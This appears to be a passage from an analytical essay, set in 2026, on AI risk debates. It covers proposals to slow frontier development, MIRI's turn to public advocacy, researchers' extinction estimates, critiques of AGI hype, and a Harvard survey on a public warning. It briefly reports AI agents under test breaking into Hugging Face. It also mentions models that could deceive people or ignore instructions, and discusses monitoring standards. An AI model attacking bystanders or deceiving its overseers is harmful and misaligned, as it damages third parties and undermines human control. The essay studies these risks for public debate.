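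Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He thinks researchers can now learn a lot about later models from current ones. OpenAI had used the same belief to defend releasing models, while Amodei uses it to argue that extra time would now be worth having. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, ethics researchers including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell had opposed the 2023 letter for a different reason, arguing that it ignored present misuse of AI in favour of hypothetical threats.

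Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected a coordinated slowdown a few days after Amodei's essay appeared, relying on a forecast about the market. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, quotes his view that trust and alignment are becoming the capabilities that will distinguish AI models. He argues that customers won't want agents that ignore their instructions and that companies are liable for the harm their systems cause. In the model above, he expects g to shrink or even become negative, because the more careful company wins the customers. His example was Meta's own Muse model, which the company delayed for several months to work on safety and security without asking its rivals to wait. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, places him close to Jensen Huang of the chipmaker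 Nvidia, who has told AI companies to "run as fast as they can".

The market argument works best for harm to a company's own customers. Hugging Face was a bystander, attacked by agents that were being tested rather than sold. Liability gives companies a reason to avoid harming bystanders too, but it can't make a company pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. The delay of Muse shows that a company will sometimes postpone a release voluntarily, but not that it would do so if it might lose its lead.

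Zuckerberg rejects a slowdown, but he disagrees with its supporters less in practice than that suggests. He supports independent evaluators and said Meta would devote most of its computing power to products for people rather than to a race for self-improvement. If every company did that, the automation of AI research might slow even without an agreement. Companies' positions also fit their commercial interests. A common limit could protect the leading companies, while Meta has more to gain from being free to catch up.

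In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that by November he was proposing that companies agree not to develop models beyond a common threshold until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific standard. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the proposal.

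Pachocki suggested *perplexity* as one measure for the threshold. It measures how uncertain a model is about the next *token*, a word or part of a word. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then:

loss = average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss

Exame reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. Assuming natural logarithms, as in the formula, these are perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki thinks new capabilities might appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but he doesn't know what they would be. There could therefore be unpleasant surprises even if perplexity falls smoothly, so relying on lessons from the previous model is risky.

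Perplexity would be awkward to use as a legal limit. Companies test their models on different data, so their figures aren't comparable, and later training can make a model much more capable without changing the perplexity measured at the first stage of training. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measures.

Pachocki and Amodei want to slow down for similar reasons, but they explain the recent acceleration differently. Amodei thinks the main cause is AI's help in building new AI. Pachocki attributes the acceleration at OpenAI mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation, though he expects AI to help find improvements in the first stage of training as soon as 2027. Each may be right about his own company. OpenAI's figures show that automation is still uneven. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate on research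 tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. They succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, but only 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models for users.

### How long a slowdown would need to last

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed a "speed limit" on self-improvement. A company that developed a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, and a public agency could extend the wait. Anthropic would try a 14-day version voluntarily. Amodei still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, its benefits are so great, and he believes people can build it safely.

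The AI Futures Project replied the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and raced on, American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing to it. Lifland welcomed the waiting period but estimated that it would buy little time:

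| Wait before a new model can help build later ones | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from the group's own model, each with wide uncertainty, for a wait that applies throughout the period of rapid progress. By the same model's estimate, delaying one large training run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks two or three days is slightly too low.

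Amodei and Lifland both expect AI to speed up its own development very soon, but only one of them wants a pause. They disagree about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Amodei thought in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it will take many years, longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown in only one country would end too soon.

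thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would accept a pause that also bound every other relevant country and company. Only the first of Amodei's three objections, that authoritarian states might get ahead, depends on who else takes part. If he said yes, he and Lifland would disagree mainly about diplomacy. If he said no, the dispute would be about how hard AI is to make safe and how much people would lose by waiting. thezvi also doubts that the evaluators working inside the companies have really received the access an employee would have, since the companies still want to protect their intellectual property. Even transparency, the measure with the widest support, becomes contentious once somebody has to decide which documents to hand over.

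## How forecasts shape what researchers tell the public

Most researchers would agree that they should inform the public accurately, but they disagree about which colleagues fail to. A researcher who expects dangerous systems within a few years will think that silence about the danger misleads the public, because people take it as reassurance. Researchers who doubt that AGI is coming will think exaggeration is misleading, which fits the UCL finding that they named hype as their main worry far more often than those who expect AGI did.

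### MIRI's move from research to public warning

MIRI is the clearest case of an organisation that came to see staying silent as a failure. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided that assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research, and its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called public communication and policy change the institute's "new top priority".

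MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, described the aim more bluntly as convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. If governments would not go that far, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later.

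MIRI said it made the change mainly because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and had become more hopeful that governments might act. In 2023 the public took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. An article by Yudkowsky was *Time* magazine's most visited page for a week, and Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum by asking attendees how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

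Timelines seem to have mattered less. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away and the mean was 14.6 years, with one person expecting it in 52 years. GPT-4 made some of them more pessimistic, but MIRI wrote that its timelines had already been short. Someone who also expected AGI in nine years but thought alignment would take five would have had good reason to continue the research.

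The order of events supports MIRI's explanation. In December 2020 its president, Nate Soares, wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI (2024) dates the start of its public work to 2023. MIRI therefore put its loss of hope on record before it changed its work, which is rare in this field. That loss of hope was more about the difficulty of the problem than the date of AGI. An institute whose research has failed also has a practical reason to find other work, and MIRI's documents can't show how much that mattered.

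MIRI called its policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" but chose them because every other plan it knew of looked worse. Its strategy update included a dissenting note in favor of keeping a substantial focus on research, aimed at government scientists and decision-makers in AI companies. The reason given was that good technical arguments were scarcer than philosophical appeals to the public. One reader feared that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical work.

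### The 2023 statement and the testimonies of 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% of American voters agreed with the statement in a poll two months later, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey.

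The sentence contained no probability, date or definition, so someone who saw a 1% chance of extinction this century could sign it alongside someone who saw a 50% chance by 2030. This made broad agreement possible, but it left readers to guess the numbers. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recount that less than two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres said scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on par with nuclear war. The signatories had compared how much priority the dangers deserved, not how large they were. Fisher and Severini also object that Guterres presented a divided community as having one opinion.

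In 2026 researchers began to speak individually and to give numbers. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on 8 September that his former employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were "gambling with our lives". He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports his accusation that Anthropic was racing to build superintelligence first because it believed it was the only responsible company. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports that one of his posts received over 172 million views.

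Newspapers reported different claims from Coxon. Cyprus Mail's *Not AI doom* (2026) quotes his own forecast of "a strong chance that we could all die in the next two years" unless progress slows. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) quotes him as saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This claim about his colleagues' views can't be checked against existing surveys because they reached so few people who train frontier models.

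Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, collected video testimonies from current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The researchers insist that their fear is sincere and not a marketing strategy (Seetharaman, *Les chercheurs en IA mettent en garde les entreprises*, Reuters). They also say AI companies value people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, described the leading companies as racing more or less blindfolded.

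Geoffrey Irving, who also took part, has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and calls for a pause. He doesn't claim the number is precise. It reflects basic disputes about AI that he thinks nobody will settle until it is too late to change course, so he wants people to act before they are settled.

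| Researcher | Estimate | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving, Resolution | About 50% that everyone dies | Depends on what people do in the next 2 to 10 years |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% that AI leads to extinction | None reported |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% that AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

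These numbers are not directly comparable because Williams' 70% applies only if nobody intervenes. If he thought a slowdown had a 50% chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40% (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10%). The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Nanda calling his own figure "ridiculously high", and a 10% risk of extinction would be intolerable in any other industry.

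Palisade set out to collect warnings, so researchers who think the danger is exaggerated had little reason to take part. The testimonies are therefore poor evidence of how many people with inside knowledge are afraid, though they are good evidence that some are.

### Rules against premature claims of AGI

The best-developed rules for avoiding exaggeration come from a group at Delft University of Technology. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, were responding to a widely shared paper in which researchers claimed that language models had learned literal maps of the world. The evidence came from a *linear probe*, a simple statistical model that tries to predict a fact, such as a city's latitude, from the numbers inside a neural network:

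predicted fact = internal activations × fitted weights

Altmeyer and colleagues showed how easily a probe can succeed. They mixed the true coordinates of places with random noise, added irrelevant data, and fed everything into a small, untrained network. A probe fitted to some of the places then produced a rough but recognisable map of others. Because the network had learned nothing, the map could not be a sign of understanding.

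The comparison is imperfect because the team had put the coordinates into the network's input. The language models in the original study received only place names, so they must have learned the locations in training. Probing an untrained copy of the same language model would be a fairer test.

The second example is more convincing. It uses a language model trained to tell whether statements by the US Federal Reserve favour higher or lower interest rates. A probe could predict inflation from the model's activations about as well as a simple forecast based on past inflation. The team then tested the probe on sentences about the number of birds, including one about doves drifting into "dovelation territory". It predicted higher inflation when birds were multiplying and lower inflation when they were declining, although the effect was somewhat weaker than for sentences about prices. A model that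 understood the economy should not associate more doves with rising prices, so this one seems to have responded largely to the wording.

Altmeyer and colleagues propose three rules. Researchers should discuss how their biases, including the tendency to see human qualities in machines, might affect how they interpret a result. They should draw no conclusions about AGI without a strong test, meaning one that the claim would probably fail if it were false. And the field should define "intelligence" and "AGI" precisely and let outsiders review and audit how it measures them. Altmeyer and colleagues also want people to assume, until a test shows otherwise, that a system is only recombining its training data.

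That starting assumption works well for claims of achievement, since a company that announces a step towards AGI should have to prove it. It works badly for claims of danger, because failing to prove that a system is dangerous doesn't show that it is safe. Someone who expects dangerous systems soon would instead want the company to prove that its system is safe. Two researchers could therefore agree that a piece of evidence is weak, but one would ask the public to ignore it while the other asked for precautions.

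Later results have weakened some of the sceptics' examples. In 2024 the Delft group played down AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system that solved hard geometry problems, partly because logic programs had been proving theorems in Euclidean geometry since the 1950s. AI systems have since performed well enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Kestin and Soares say this happened more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021. An OpenAI model has also disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Given these results, programs that check the consequences of fixed rules are no longer a good comparison for what AI can do in mathematics.

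The Delft group's rules have held up better than its examples. The Olympiad forecasts came close to the test the group wanted, since people recorded their expectations before the result. Mathematicians can also check a proof without deciding whether the model "understands" it. The bird example likewise offers little reassurance to anyone worried about safety, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did real damage whether or not they understood anything.

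The Delft group also questions AGI as an objective, asking whether AI's promise lies in general intelligence or in useful general-purpose tools. They point out that nobody wonders whether a Swiss army knife is intelligent. This objection would apply even if someone reached AGI in 2028, because a goal without an agreed definition is a poor guide to what counts as progress.

### Inevitability and commercial interest

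Sceptics also object to the claim that AGI is inevitable, which half of the researchers in the UCL survey accepted. Fisher and Severini trace the idea through writers who took progress in one technology as a law of history. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal extraction, and he later predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1983 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued that it was more certain that superhuman intelligence would arrive than how it would. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but believes new ones always take over and keep overall progress exponential.

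Ten years later, Vinge added to his argument that people would do anything to be first because so much would be at stake. Fisher and Severini think this belief helps create the race it predicts, because it makes restraint look futile. Coxon's account of Anthropic fits this reasoning, though it is one former employee's view.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that AGI's vagueness is commercially useful. *Deep hype* means promises to transform civilisation that are too distant for anyone to check. These promises keep investors interested longer than ordinary hype does. Unlike a firm that promises insulin, a firm that promises AGI can avoid visible failure by redefining the term. Belsunces Gonçalves concludes that deep hype weakens democratic oversight and makes private companies look like the natural guardians of humanity's future.

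Both papers rely mainly on interpreting texts. Vinge and Kurzweil did make these claims, and companies do define AGI differently, but neither paper measures whether talk of inevitability raises investment or weakens regulation. A researcher could test the effect on investment by comparing the money raised by similar companies that do and don't promise AGI. Fisher and Severini also go too far when they treat the dispute as more philosophical than technical. The Forecasting Research Institute did find that forecasters with opposite views started from different assumptions about history, but the AI Futures team changed its forecast dates sharply after METR published new measurements.

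Events in 2026 count against part of the deep-hype argument. A forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is easy to check, at least for people inside the companies. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have also asked for limits on the pace of development, which is inconsistent with calling regulation obsolete.

Their requests could still serve their interests. An Irish Times columnist lists several possible motives, including wanting to slow an enormously expensive race, form a cartel with friendly regulators, or prevent stricter rules from outside. The columnist finds these suspicions natural but still supports a slowdown, because banks, drug makers and nuclear plants are regulated too. According to The Week, *National Review* thought Amodei and Altman would benefit if the government turned their companies into something like utilities.

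A sincere warning can still favour large companies. Suppose a government frightened by such warnings requires every developer of powerful AI to pay for safety audits costing 50 million dollars a year. A company with tens of billions in revenue could easily afford them, while a start-up might close. The large company would gain even if every researcher who asked for the audits was sincere. The researchers filmed by Palisade say that their fear isn't marketing, which addresses their motives but not the sceptics' worry about who benefits.

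Seetharaman reports that Anthropic planned to tell potential investors in its stock market flotation that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential" risks to humanity. The disclosure is only modest evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe this. Such a warning could discourage investors, which gives the company a reason not to invent it, but companies also list remote dangers in these documents to protect themselves from lawsuits.

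### What a mistaken warning or denial would cost

If a warning is wrong, people may give up useful technology, hand power to a few companies and stop listening to researchers. The warning may also encourage the race it was meant to stop, because a politician who hears that AI will be overwhelmingly powerful may decide to get it first. President Trump called the warnings of catastrophe a hoax, but he also said that "whoever wins with AI wins". If researchers wrongly deny a danger, governments could be left without safeguards when they need them.

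Suppose a warning would prevent the catastrophe if the danger is real. Let p be the probability that it is, L the loss if nobody warns, and C the cost of a false alarm. Warning is worthwhile if:

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C ÷ (C + L)

If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for warning the public is 1%, so a researcher who puts the risk at 10% should speak up and one who puts it at 0.1% shouldn't. The harm done by a false alarm matters just as much. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Washington State broadcaster TVW that the capture and centralised control of AI is "the biggest danger", because AI will shape all the information people receive. If alarm about extinction leads to that outcome, a false alarm would be very harmful, and a researcher would need to think extinction much more likely to justify a warning.

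A researcher can use a threshold to decide whether to speak publicly about a risk, but that threshold should not affect the probability she gives. High stakes are a good reason to warn the public forcefully about a 5% risk, but a researcher who overstates that figure for effect is misleading people, even if she is right to be worried.

These disputes won't be resolved quickly. If a listener thinks the true risk over the next ten years is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, and ten years pass safely, she should still give the 10% estimate a 47% chance of having been right (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999)). If the higher estimate were 70% instead, that chance would fall to 23%. A safe decade would therefore be little evidence against Hubinger's warning, and if a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to confirm it. Forecasts of smaller events, such as Amodei's warning about what a swarm of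 agents might do within 6 to 12 months, are much more useful for judging who is reliable.

People can also reject the most extreme forecast and still want caution. The Cyprus Mail columnist calls the risk of extinction "probably vanishingly small" but supports slowing down, because AI could easily cause smaller catastrophes.

### A public warning at Harvard

Few studies have measured how audiences react to hearing a researcher's warning in person. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares of MIRI surveyed people before and after an event on 11 March 2026 about Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35, raising counterarguments gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. One counterargument was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds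 of AI because they learn from human writing.

About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies continue largely unimpeded, choosing from seven ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This overstates the change, since the mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents didn't change their answer. Agreement with the 2023 statement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%.

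Of the 35 people who changed their estimate, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Kestin and Soares compared two explanations, one in which each change had a 29-in-35 chance of being upward and one in which up and down were equally likely:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,700

The answers were about 3,700 times more likely under the first explanation. That is the highest ratio any fixed chance of moving upward could produce, because 29 in 35 is the share observed. Even a much lower ratio would rule out luck.

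The size of the change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The better-informed people probably kept their estimates because they had heard the arguments before. The groups had started with similar estimates, so already being near 100% doesn't explain the difference. The fall among experts comes from two people and could easily be chance. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had found the talk surprising might have decided that they hadn't known much.

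The audience had chosen to attend an evening about a book with an alarming title. Their median estimate was 50% before anyone spoke, compared with 5% among AI researchers in a 2023 AI Impacts survey, though that survey did not ask people to assume unimpeded development. People curious enough about such a book to attend may also be easier to persuade than those who stayed at home. If nobody outside the 89 changed their mind, the mean rise for the whole audience would be about 3 points rather than 6.

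There was also no comparison group, and people answered the second survey straight after hearing Soares argue his side. Some may have given the answer they thought was expected. Field found no clear effect in his reading experiment, which did have a comparison group, but an hour with a speaker is a stronger influence than a few minutes of reading. A repeat at Harvard could randomly assign people to hear Soares, a sceptic or a talk on another subject, and survey them again months later.

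Respondents also became more confident, especially those who had known little about the subject. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But a persuasive speaker who was wrong would also make people more confident, and a sceptic's talk might have made the same newcomers just as confident of the opposite view.

### Norms that both sides could accept

Researchers who disagree about AGI could still follow the same rules when they speak in public. The first is to give a probability together with the outcome, the period and any conditions. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median view among surveyed AI researchers was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The survey question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, which he left out.

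Sceptics could be equally precise. A sceptic could replace "AGI is hype", which is impossible to check, with a forecast that there is less than a 5% chance that a company will have run for a year without human staff by 2035, and say what result would change her mind. Sceptics who distrust such numbers could give a rough range or say that they have no reliable estimate, as long as they don't then tell people that the risk is negligible.

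Researchers should also tell the public which of their claims are measured results and which are forecasts. METR's account of the attack on Hugging Face is a result, while Amodei's fear of a more capable swarm is a forecast that builds on it. The same applies to a sceptic who shows that one small model confuses doves with prices and then concludes that larger models understand nothing.

Finally, speakers should disclose what they stand to gain. A financial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, but the public can weigh a warning or a denial better if it knows who paid for it. Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* notes that Coxon left Anthropic before his stock options vested, so he gave up money before he spoke. The interests of nonprofits are easier to overlook. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* asks for donations partly to build a communications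 team. MIRI told donors in 2024 that its simpler message might be easier to fund than its research had been, though it also said it had about two years of reserves and did not urgently need money. Altmeyer and colleagues disclose that a project run with the bank ING paid for some of their work.
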